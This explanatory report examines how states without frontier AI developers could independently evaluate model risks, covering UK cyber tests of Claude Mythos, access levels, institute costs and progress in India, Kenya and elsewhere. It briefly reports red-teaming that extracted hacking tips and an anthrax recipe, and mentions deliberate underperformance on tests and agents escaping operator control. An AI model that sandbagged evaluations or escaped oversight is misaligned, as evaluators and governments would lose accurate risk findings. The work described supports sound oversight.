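# Independent AI evaluation for states outside the leading powers

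## Why do most states depend on others to learn how dangerous an AI model is?

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI models by people who answer to neither the developer nor the developer's home government. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. A model that drafts contracts and writes software may also help someone break into a power grid's control systems or work out how to make a pathogen. Every government has to decide whether to let such a model into its ministries, warn its banks, and regulate it, but most cannot find out for themselves how dangerous it is.

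### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2025 overview by Kore and Dhawan, lists four kinds. Automated assessments run the model through large sets of tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to make it produce harmful output. Uplift studies measure how much more people can do with the model's help, including things they should not do. Agent evaluations give the model some autonomy and track what it does.

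An evaluation usually produces a report full of comparisons. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a 21-page report by a US government testing centre on a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It placed GLM-5.2's overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, and its skill at cyber tasks near that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. According to the summary published with the report by NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the centre, a gain of 400 points on the ability scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about ten times in eleven.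 NIST also gave 95% confidence intervals and warned that the safeguard tests covered only attempts to defeat the safeguards by clever prompting. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can get around those safeguards.

A risk finding is a published or shared conclusion that a model does or does not pose a stated danger, and none of this is one yet. The statement "about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6" becomes a risk finding only when someone also judges how much harm a model with that skill could do, and competent readers may disagree about that.

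The tests have weaknesses too. Kore and Dhawan cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who warn that developers can train a model on the test questions. The researchers also warn that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so results for one version may not hold for the next. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an AI agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made along the way.

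### Where risk findings come from

Developers produce most evaluations of how dangerous AI models are, by testing their own models and publishing what they choose. They also invite outside evaluators. METR in Berkeley specialises in testing whether models can replicate themselves autonomously, and Apollo Research in London in testing whether they deceive. These groups have their own methods and reputations, but a company can limit their access or stop working with them. Company-funded checking is about to grow. The American companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

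The remaining source is the AI safety institute, a government-backed body that evaluates models and usually has no power to regulate them. Britain started the first in April 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised it access to models before release. The United States announced its own that November, Japan followed early in 2024, and the institutes then formed an international network. Even an institute normally needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, so nearly every finding about a closed model depends on a company's consent, whoever publishes it.

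### The American evaluator

Because so many frontier developers are American, the US government's evaluator, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has unusual influence abroad. CAISSI is part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. Under President Biden it was called the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then changed the name again in 2026, when an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

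On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described a small and unsettled office that receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. All of this relies on unnamed sources, though they were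 cited by different outlets and their accounts are consistent.

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which slightly overstates the change. In June, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments but let it continue testing internally, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story. Yet the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July, and in October it issued voluntary guidance with two security agencies on handling AI agents that escape their operators' control, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The lists of recent work on NIST's news page include assessments of two models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both are Chinese, so foreign governments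 won't find an assessment of an American model from that year there.

Foreign governments have several reasons to hesitate before relying on this office, and one is its mandate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating national-security risks among the centre's tasks, but also representing US interests so as to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A ministry in Nairobi or Brasília deciding whether to regulate an American model would be taking its risk advice from a body instructed to argue against heavy regulation.

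The centre also had no basis in law as of June, when the House Science Committee approved a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The executive could therefore still reshape it more or less at will. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the centre had already renegotiated its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities.

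Secrecy makes these states' position worse. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for testing models with advanced cyber abilities before release. Hickok's opinion article *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) points out that the scheme's benchmark is classified and that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. A public benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But the administration has also declined to hand over key documents about the scheme, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Meanwhile, Washington has acted on its own view of the risks by forcing Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models,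 as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports.

Nobody has shown that the White House changed any of the centre's findings. Some people told the Associated Press that a closer tie to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money, and OpenAI, which has an interest in a friendly and competent tester, has praised its work. But when the centre says nothing about a model, a foreign government now cannot tell whether its staff tested the model and found little, found something and kept it secret, or never had the money to run the test.

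### Epistemic dependence and the three grades of check

Epistemic dependence means having to take a claim on someone else's word because one cannot test it. Everybody lives with some of it; a patient does not rerun the laboratory's blood test. It becomes a serious problem when the party making the claim has a stake in the answer and the party receiving it would not notice a mistake. A state in that position can only decide how far to trust the speaker, and its decision then has little to do with whether the finding is right. It may dismiss a sound warning as American trade policy, or accept a weak one and stop its own firms from using a useful model. It can misjudge reassurances in the same way.

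A check is a way to test a finding without relying on whoever issued it. Checks come in three grades, which differ in what they require and which errors they catch.

Critical reading needs only the published report and someone trained to read it. A careful reader of the GLM-5.2 assessment can see which kinds of attack CAISI left out, check whether two models' confidence intervals overlap, and object when a politician cites the report for something CAISI did not measure. But the reader still has to take every number on trust, and critical reading is impossible when an evaluator publishes nothing.

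In a re-analysis, the original evaluator hands over the tasks, the scores and the step-by-step records of what the model did, and a second team rescores the model's work and redoes the statistics. This catches faulty marking, selective reporting and error margins that are too narrow. It would also catch the mistake made by Kapoor's flight-booking agent, which is in the record even if the final answer looks right. But re-analysis cannot repair a test that the first team ran badly. A model's results depend on elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and extra training to draw out the most it can do. If the original testers did this poorly, their data understates the model's abilities no matter who analyses it.

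Direct testing means running one's own tests on the model. Only this grade can expose a danger that nobody thought to look for, or show that earlier tests failed to draw out the model's full abilities. It is also the most demanding grade, because it takes skilled staff, computing power and access to the model, preferably before release. The version tested should preferably lack the refusals and filters that ordinary users meet, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. A less skilled team will find less, so a new institute's report of no danger is weaker evidence than its report of a danger.

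The grade a state can reach depends on the model as well as on the state. Any country with suitable hardware and staff can test GLM-5.2 directly, and CAISI knows this, which gives it some incentive to report accurately. That incentive is missing for findings about an unreleased American model, which other countries can't check in this way.

### Three positions

Britain has both an institute and frequent access to models. A 2026 article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the only non-American body given access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. Within a week the institute published a warning that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. It has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and has evaluated more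 than 30 frontier models. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, it found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users work towards biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them. The article is an admiring opinion piece by a Google-sponsored policy fellow, but it gives a sober explanation of the institute's success, crediting early political backing, money, recruits from the leading laboratories and Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Few other states could copy its Five Eyes membership. The institute's access depends on agreements with companies, and it cannot compel them to do anything.

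Other states have an institute, or an office that does similar work, but little access. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, Kenya, France and the European Union were founding members of the international network, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and India have set up or announced institutes. Their situations vary, and some may see more than is public, but according to CEPA none of them had Mythos to test. Such an institute can read others' findings critically, re-analyse any data it is given, and test whatever is already public.

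The largest group of states has neither. The countries named above, together with Britain, the United States and China, come to about 40 of the United Nations' 193 members, even counting every European Union member as served by the EU's own AI Office. The other 150 or so governments learn about frontier risks from company publications, the press and other governments. Kore and Dhawan note that institutes cluster in Western and high-income Asian countries, and that newcomers from poorer regions could become token members of the network if they lack money and technical staff.

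### Four remedies and three tests

Four kinds of arrangement might reduce this dependence:

- Regional institutes: a group of neighbouring states, or one state on its own, builds a body that evaluates models for it.
- Guaranteed access: a law, treaty or binding contract obliges developers to let qualified outside evaluators test their models, so that access no longer depends on goodwill.
- Pooled secretariats: several states jointly fund and govern a standing technical staff that tests models or analyses shared data for all of them.
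- Rotating assessment roles: a task in testing or reviewing models passes from one state's experts to another's by a fixed rule.

They can be combined, and a pooled secretariat without guaranteed access might have very little to analyse.

Three tests apply to each arrangement. The first is feasibility, meaning whether states with modest budgets and few specialists could run it and whether the companies and governments that control the models would go along with it. The second is security risk, the added chance that a model, a method for defeating its safeguards, or a dangerous test result leaks or falls into the wrong hands because more people handle it. The third is the effect on acceptance, meaning whether excluded states (those with no frontier developer and no assured access before release) become readier to accept well-founded findings and better able to reject weak ones.

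## What does a state need in order to test a frontier model itself?

Direct testing is the most demanding grade of check. It requires a precise claim to test, suitable tasks, skilled people, money and access to the model. The UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 are a good example because the institute published its run counts and budgets, along with many of its doubts.

### One evaluation, from claim to report

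An evaluation starts with a risk claim specific enough that a test could show it to be false. For example, an institute can test whether Mythos, given a foothold in a small company's poorly defended network, can take over the whole network without human help, whereas "Mythos is dangerous" is too vague to test. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network (NAAIMES), recommends that outside evaluators start in much the same way, by settling why the evaluation is happening and then defining exactly what it measures and leaves out.

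The second step is a threat model, a description of who could do what harm. Here the attacker already has a way into the network, can pay for heavy use of the model, and faces no defenders. Testing a claim about novices making a pathogen would need a different design, probably an uplift study with human volunteers and biologists to judge their work.

A state also needs tasks to give the model. The UK AISI tests single skills with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit one weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. To test a whole attack, the institute built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network where a full takeover requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. Building such a simulation takes people who know how real intrusions unfold. NAAIMES suggests that new evaluators start by surveying public benchmarks instead, checking that each is still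 hard enough to distinguish between strong models and that developers have not trained on its questions.

Then the institute has to obtain the model. Anthropic gave the UK AISI a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during development) and later a newer one.

Elicitation comes next, and small differences in it can change the result completely. METR (2024) advised evaluators to do at least basic fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) and to give the model tools, a way to run commands and see the output, and help keeping track of long jobs. Evaluators must also decide how long to let the model work, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The UK AISI allowed each Mythos run 100 million tokens. No model it tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million, according to the UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An institute that capped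 its runs at 2.5 million, the limit the UK AISI uses to compare models over time, would have recorded only failures and might have reassured its government on that basis.

Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with budgets up to hundreds of times the usual size. The extra tokens added about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. They added only about 0.3 points on the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and the medical conversations of HealthBench. The FrontierMath figure is rough, because it rests on only 12 problems and varies a lot between models. A small institute could sensibly economise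 on medical questions and pay for long runs on cyber tasks, where most models' scores were still rising at the largest budgets.

The same paper shows how easily two honest evaluators could publish different scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model resubmit its answer raised its success by 25 points with feedback on whether each attempt was right, and by 9 points without it. Neither method is wrong, but the first is closer to a hacker's situation, because an attacker finds out whether a break-in worked.

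The institute then repeats the test. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

A human baseline makes those numbers easier to interpret. The UK AISI's figure of 20 hours for a person to complete the simulation is only an estimate. Even in its suite of shorter tasks, the institute has timed experts on just over a third and relied on expert guesses for the rest. A new institute could pay local security professionals to attempt the tasks without needing any developer's agreement.

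The last step is to write a report that states how uncertain the results are. The UK AISI wrote that its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network. Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. But it got stuck on the ordinary computer network in front of the industrial equipment, so the failure was poor evidence that it couldn't attack such equipment. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the country's institute argues that evaluators should give enough detail for others to understand and trust a result. It makes an exception for details that would help an attacker, such as hazardous datasets and methods for defeating safeguards.

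### Why ten runs settle so little

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer Mythos checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If two institutes each ran the same model ten times and published success rates of 30% and 60%, the press would report a dispute, and a minister would have to choose which institute to believe.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two institutes measuring the same thing would see a gap at least this wide by luck alone. Together, the institutes had 9 successes in 20 runs. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of those runs belong to the first institute, and in 68,332 of them the successes split three to six or more unevenly, in either direction. Dividing the second number by the first gives a p-value of about 0.37, far above the 0.05 cutoff researchers usually use for calling a difference real.

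The ten runs on The Last Ones can't establish by themselves that the newer checkpoint was stronger, but a high p-value doesn't show that the two were equally good. Other evidence suggests the newer one was stronger, because it solved Cooling Tower, a task no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

If the same proportions had held over 20 runs each, the p-value would have been 0.11, and over 30 runs each about 0.04. But an institute planning a test can't assume its results will match the true rates exactly. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, each side needs about 50 runs for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If they are 30% and 45%, each side needs about 175 runs for the same chance.

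Fifty runs are affordable. In the UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a cyber task run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At the same rates, 100 runs of 100 million tokens would cost up to $12,000, although a more expensive model could cost several times as much. Institutes can also learn more from each run by counting the steps the model completes, as the UK AISI does, instead of recording only whether it finished.

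Small samples are most dangerous when the results are reassuring. An institute that sees no successes in ten runs can't rule out a true success rate of about 30% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What each level of access can show

Several recent papers have tried to define how much of a model an outside evaluator should get. The most detailed is by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, who propose three levels:

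- Access Level 1 is "black-box". Evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, including the model's step-by-step reasoning. They can also use a version trained without refusals and switch off the filters, and the company gives them basic information about the model.
- Access Level 2 is "grey-box". It adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, more detail on how the company ran its own tests, and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each next token.
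- Access Level 3 is "white-box". Evaluators can see and change the model's internal workings and read the company's full test reports.

They set a minimum of 20 business days for the first two levels and longer for the third. Each level bundles together several kinds of access, which suit different risk claims:

| What the institute gets | Claims it can test | Claims it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
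| Public interface, after release | Whether users can get dangerous help by clever prompting | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Safeguards-off version | What the model could do for someone who has got past its refusals | Abilities that appear only after further training |
| Visible reasoning | Whether a failure looks like refusal, inability or deliberate underperformance | Whether the written reasoning fully explains the answer |
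| Fine-tuning | How dangerous the model could become if someone trained it further | Hidden behaviour that the chosen training examples don't bring out |
| Internal records | Whether the company's published results match its own tests | Dangers that the company never tested for |
| Weights, or a full view of the internals | Whether the model has abilities or tendencies that its answers conceal | How much harm those abilities would do in practice |

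Testers can learn a lot about a model's safeguards from prompts alone. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the UK AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The team also extracted a recipe for anthrax from another chatbot after an algorithm sent the chatbot thousands of prompts. But to claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, testers need access to at least a version with the safeguards turned off.

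Deeper access can also make up for a shortage of runs. On a short-answer test, log-probabilities show how likely the model is to give the right answer, so evaluators don't have to ask the question fifty times. Log-probabilities would probably help much less with a 32-step attack, where each step depends on what happened before.

Even the deepest level of access does not require a developer to hand over the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes full access from "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run any analysis they like on the model without copying its weights. How well such arrangements protect the weights is a separate question.

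In practice, most outside evaluations rely on black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues found no case in public information of an outside evaluator getting white-box access to a closed model. The Times reported that the UK AISI gets no information about how the leading models are trained. The UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Such short testing periods make other kinds of access less useful, because evaluators have no time to read the records or design new tests.

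To check the claim about The Last Ones, a second institute would need only Level 1 access and enough time to do its runs. A company's assurance that its model isn't hiding any abilities is much harder to check, and may require access that no outsider has yet had.

### What a small institute would cost

The UK AISI is the largest of the institutes with published figures. The Times counted roughly 100 employees, while AISI claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Its annual budget is about £66 million ($88 million), compared with $10 million for the American centre, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Larger sums in the press, such as the £360 million in the Times, evidently cover several years. Britain has also put £10.5 million (about $14 million) into a Centre for AI Measurement at its national metrology laboratory, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre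 for AI Measurement means for the future*, but that centre develops ways of testing AI products and doesn't look for catastrophic risks.

A minimal institute could be much smaller than the British one if it tested one danger in depth, say cyber attacks, and mostly read and re-analysed other people's work on the rest. Twenty people might be enough:

- six engineers to build the tests and run them
- three researchers who specialise in elicitation
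- three cybersecurity specialists
- two specialists in biology and chemistry
- one statistician
- two people to secure the computers and premises
- three people to direct the institute, negotiate with developers and write reports

The yearly costs might look like this. Apart from the usage fees, which draw on the UK AISI's figures, they are assumptions and could easily be off by half:

| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
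|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 people at $150,000 each, including overheads | $3.0 million |
| Computing | 32 rented AI chips running all year at $3 an hour | $0.8 million |
| Secure premises | Locked rooms, separate network, vetting | $0.5 million |
| Model usage fees | About ten models, with repeats and failed runs | $0.5 million |
| Tasks and human baselines | Contractors and paid experts | $0.7 million |
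| Total | | $5.5 million |

The budget for usage fees is generous. Running the UK AISI's suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times each, at $10 a run, costs about $3,600 per model. Most of the usage budget is for long simulations, expensive models and runs that go wrong while the engineers are still fixing the test. The rented chips are for fine-tuning and for running open-weight models, since developers run closed models on their own servers.

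Judging by the British figures, $5.5 million seems low. £66 million among 100 employees is £660,000 each, more than four times the £145,000 that the Times gives as the institute's top salary below senior leadership. Even with 200 employees, it would be £330,000 each, more than double that salary. Much of the budget must therefore go on things other than pay, and an institute that wanted to run its own tests for several dangers could expect the same.

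### The scarcest inputs and the free ones

Access to unreleased models is the scarcest input, because an institute can't buy it on the market. The next scarcest is people who know how to get the best out of a frontier model. Most of them learned this at the companies that build such models, which pay far more than governments do. The Times reported that the British institute has trouble recruiting even though it can hire people who have worked at OpenAI and Google, some of whom gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages. The institute is also in the same city as Google DeepMind's headquarters. A state without a frontier industry would have to recruit such people from abroad or train its own, and training them requires access to strong models. Cybersecurity specialists and statisticians are easier to find, since banks, telecom companies and universities employ them almost everywhere.

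An institute can rent computing power if it has the foreign currency, but a small budget won't cover large-scale research. McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment took nearly 24,000 runs. Britain has received help that few other countries can expect. In October Nvidia promised British academic safety research computing worth $50 million a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. That is more than half the UK AISI's annual budget, and Nvidia sells chips to the developers whose models the researchers will study.

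Software is the cheapest input. Inspect, which the UK AISI publishes free of charge, runs a set of tasks on a model, gives the model tools in a sealed-off environment, scores the results and logs every step. It comes with many public benchmarks installed. McFadyen and colleagues used it for their experiment, so a new institute could start with the same basic set-up as the UK AISI's researchers. Two institutes that use Inspect can also exchange logs and re-analyse each other's runs. Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, also includes ready-made benchmarks.

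Free guidance is available too. The UK AISI has published an engineering playbook and a checklist of good practice for elicitation. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to begin with the decision their work is supposed to inform, run light tests first, and go deeper only where those tests show something, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NAAIMES's guidance covers only automated tests that others have already built. It leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies, most of the special problems of testing agents, and the interpretation of results, so an institute that followed it would still lack instructions for a simulation like The Last Ones.

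Good tasks are harder to get for free. The UK AISI keeps many of its cyber tasks private, which keeps them out of developers' training data. A government does not have to write all its own tasks. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists contractors, grant-funded outside groups and AI companies as alternatives. Buying tests from AI companies would bring back the dependence that the institute exists to reduce. The institute could avoid this by commissioning a local university or security firm to build a simulated network, which it could reuse on each new model until the test became too easy.

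## How far have India, Kenya and other non-leading states got?

India should be able to run a small institute, with twenty people and about $5.5 million a year. Its IT industry employs nearly six million people. It accounts for 16% of ChatGPT's visitors, the largest share after the United States, according to *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's policy brief for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Yet twenty months after announcing an AI safety institute, India's government was still hiring someone to help set it up.

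### India's institute

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme that pays for computing power, Indian-built models, datasets and training. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a planned "hub and spoke" design, in which universities, research bodies and companies would join a central hub and take on projects under the mission's Safe and Trusted pillar.

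The design suits a country whose experts work in many universities and firms, and the government doesn't have to hire them all. But a project grant follows a fixed plan, and the chance to test an unreleased model may come at short notice and last a few days, as it did when the UK AISI got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so someone at the hub has to be free to start at once.

The mission has chosen thirteen projects under the pillar, eight of them by the day of the announcement. The other five came from a call that opened in December 2024 and drew more than 400 proposals, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025). Both calls came before the institute, so the projects would probably exist without it. In July 2026 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the projects cover explainability, bias, privacy, algorithm auditing, deepfake detection, forensics,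 risk assessment and the security of generative AI. His list, as given in Business Standard's *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission*, included no evaluation of a frontier model.

Official accounts differ on whether the institute is already operating. In 2025 the government invited expressions of interest in setting it up, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as "working to build AI safety, security, and trust". Two months later, IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) advertised a contract post for a director who would finalise the institute's scope of work and recruit its team. In September, IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026) sought a manager to support the institute's "establishment and build-out", including its "institutional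 design". On 7 October the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, referred to the institute's formal constitution as still to come, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

The adverts are better evidence than the magazine, because a working institute would not need a new manager to help design it. Rudra Chaudhuri's *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, written for the Hindustan Times at the start of October, mentioned the advert for a director but no appointment. Chaudhuri, who works at an initiative of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, added that no Indian body, public or private, exists solely to test the models Indians use and publish independent assessments of them.

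*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report to India's parliament by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, shows how the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million) is divided among its seven pillars. Computing gets ₹4,563 crore and Safe and Trusted AI gets ₹20.46 crore, or 0.2% of the total. Overheads and contingencies get five times as much as Safe and Trusted AI.

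The institute has no line of its own in that table. Even if it received the pillar's whole budget, it would have a little over $2 million for five years, which comes to less than a tenth of the small institute's yearly cost. Salaries are lower in India, so the money would go further, but probably not ten times further. The pillar also has to pay for the thirteen projects. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital-rights group Access Now told ThePrint in February that the government had begun describing the institute as virtual and that spending on it was unclear.

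The mission as a whole has also spent more slowly than planned. According to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Together with the ₹19 crore spent in the first year, these two budgets come to about 18% of the five-year total over three years.

India lacks a team to use AI chips for evaluation, and officials have not yet settled what such a team would test. Computing power is not what limits the institute. Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha that the mission had allocated 9.3 million hours of AI chip time. The small institute's 32 chips, running day and night, would use about 280,000 hours a year, so the mission has already allocated enough for 33 years, if the chips are comparable.

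Part of the reason is that the ministry has other priorities. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reported that ministry sources shared the concern about AI safety but saw the country's task as putting AI to use. The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, has warned about foreign proprietary models, but his concern was that they would carry Indian data abroad and learn from it, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. He proposed a "judicious mix" that includes more open-weight models, which Indian engineers could also test without asking a developer for access.

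India has moved faster on rules and committees. In April 2026 the ministry formed a group to coordinate AI policy between ministries and a committee to give expert advice, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). Vaishnaw has promised a consultation paper on regulation that will cover safety and cybersecurity.

### Kenya's seat

Kenya was a founding member of the International Network in 2024 and is its only African member. Its government has since published an AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. An AI bill followed in 2026, and the Cabinet set up a committee on 30 June that year. These steps can lead to a testing body, but none of them shows that Kenya has an operating institute.

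Kenya's seat in the network does not mean it has a laboratory, because the network also admits government offices such as the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator. The seat gives Kenya the network's guidance, regular contact with stronger institutes and a part in joint tests, some of which have covered Kiswahili. That may be enough for critical reading, the cheapest kind of check, if a few officials have the time and training to do it. Three such readers would cost about $450,000 a year at the salaries assumed for the small institute, and probably much less in Nairobi.

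### Singapore, South Korea and Brazil

In 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute. The government had founded the centre two years earlier with S$50 million. A government agency also ran a red-teaming exercise in late 2024 in which people from nine Asian countries tried to get culturally biased answers from four models, including Anthropic's Claude. So Singapore has published tests of a leading American model, although they concerned stereotypes and needed no special access.

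South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a state electronics research laboratory near Seoul, with plans for about 30 staff. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis, which the American centre lacked as of June. On paper, South Korea's institute comes closest to the small institute described earlier.

Brazil has focused more on regulation. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that would have the data-protection authority coordinate AI oversight. Such an authority can demand documents from companies and fine them, but it would need different staff to judge a claim about cyber attacks. Malaysia's National AI Office, which opened the same month, also coordinates policy.

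Most of these details date from each body's founding, so staffing and budgets may have changed. The table includes the British institute for comparison.

| | Mandate | Budget | Staff | Early access to closed models | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Safety research and evaluation through partners | No line of its own; ₹20.46 crore over five years for the whole pillar | Director and manager advertised in 2026 | Did not have Mythos | No frontier evaluation among its 13 projects |
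| Kenya | Policy; seat in the network | Unclear | Unclear | Did not have Mythos | Joint tests with other members |
| Singapore | Research and testing in a university centre | S$50 million for the host centre in 2022 | Unclear | Did not have Mythos | Cultural bias; joint tests |
| South Korea | Evaluation and research, with a basis in law | Unclear | About 30 planned at launch | Did not have Mythos | Joint tests |
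| Brazil | Mainly regulation | Unclear | Unclear | Did not have Mythos | Unclear |
| Britain | Testing frontier models | About £66 million a year | More than 100 | Agreements with four developers; had Mythos | Cyber, biological and other dangers |

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Groups outside government have also begun to organise. On 20 February 2026, five organisations from Africa, India and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The five include the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, the responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and Digital Futures Lab. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* calls the network independent and led by civil society, so its members do not answer to a developer or a leading power.

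Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* lists five projects:

- benchmarks in several languages
- a taxonomy of the ways AI can endanger women and other people because of their gender
- guidelines for governments buying AI systems
- methods of evaluation
- assessments of AI in healthcare

The same account reports that Microsoft committed to investing in infrastructure and sharing data. A small network needs both, but Microsoft sells AI to the governments that would use the procurement guidelines, so the network will have to keep the company out of decisions about what to test and publish. Because the launch was so recent, the projects are better read as plans than as results.

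### What these bodies test, and what they would need to check

Leading powers report on the risks of cyber attacks, biological weapons and models that escape their operators' control. The bodies described here mostly work on language, bias, deepfakes, privacy and healthcare. India's projects on risk assessment and the security of generative AI come closest to the leading powers' concerns, but a method for assessing risk is not yet a test of whether a model can take over a network.

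Building a good bias test teaches a team a lot that would help it interpret a cyber evaluation. Dias describes how Indian researchers adapted a well-known American benchmark, which asks a model questions designed to expose stereotypes. The original covers race, gender, religion and several other categories, but not caste. The researchers dropped, rewrote and added question templates by hand, and paid people to confirm that the results made sense in India. They then machine-translated the questions into seven languages and had human translators check the translations. Finally, they had to invent new metrics before they could run any experiments, in which another AI model marked the answers.

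People who have done this work know how a badly worded task or an unreliable marker can distort a score. They could read the report on GLM-5.2 critically and, with the logs, redo its statistics. They probably could not tell whether the testers had given a model the right hacking tools, or whether the model's plan for growing a pathogen would work. A bias laboratory therefore gives its government some ability to spot careless findings about catastrophic dangers, but almost none to spot when a test has missed a danger.

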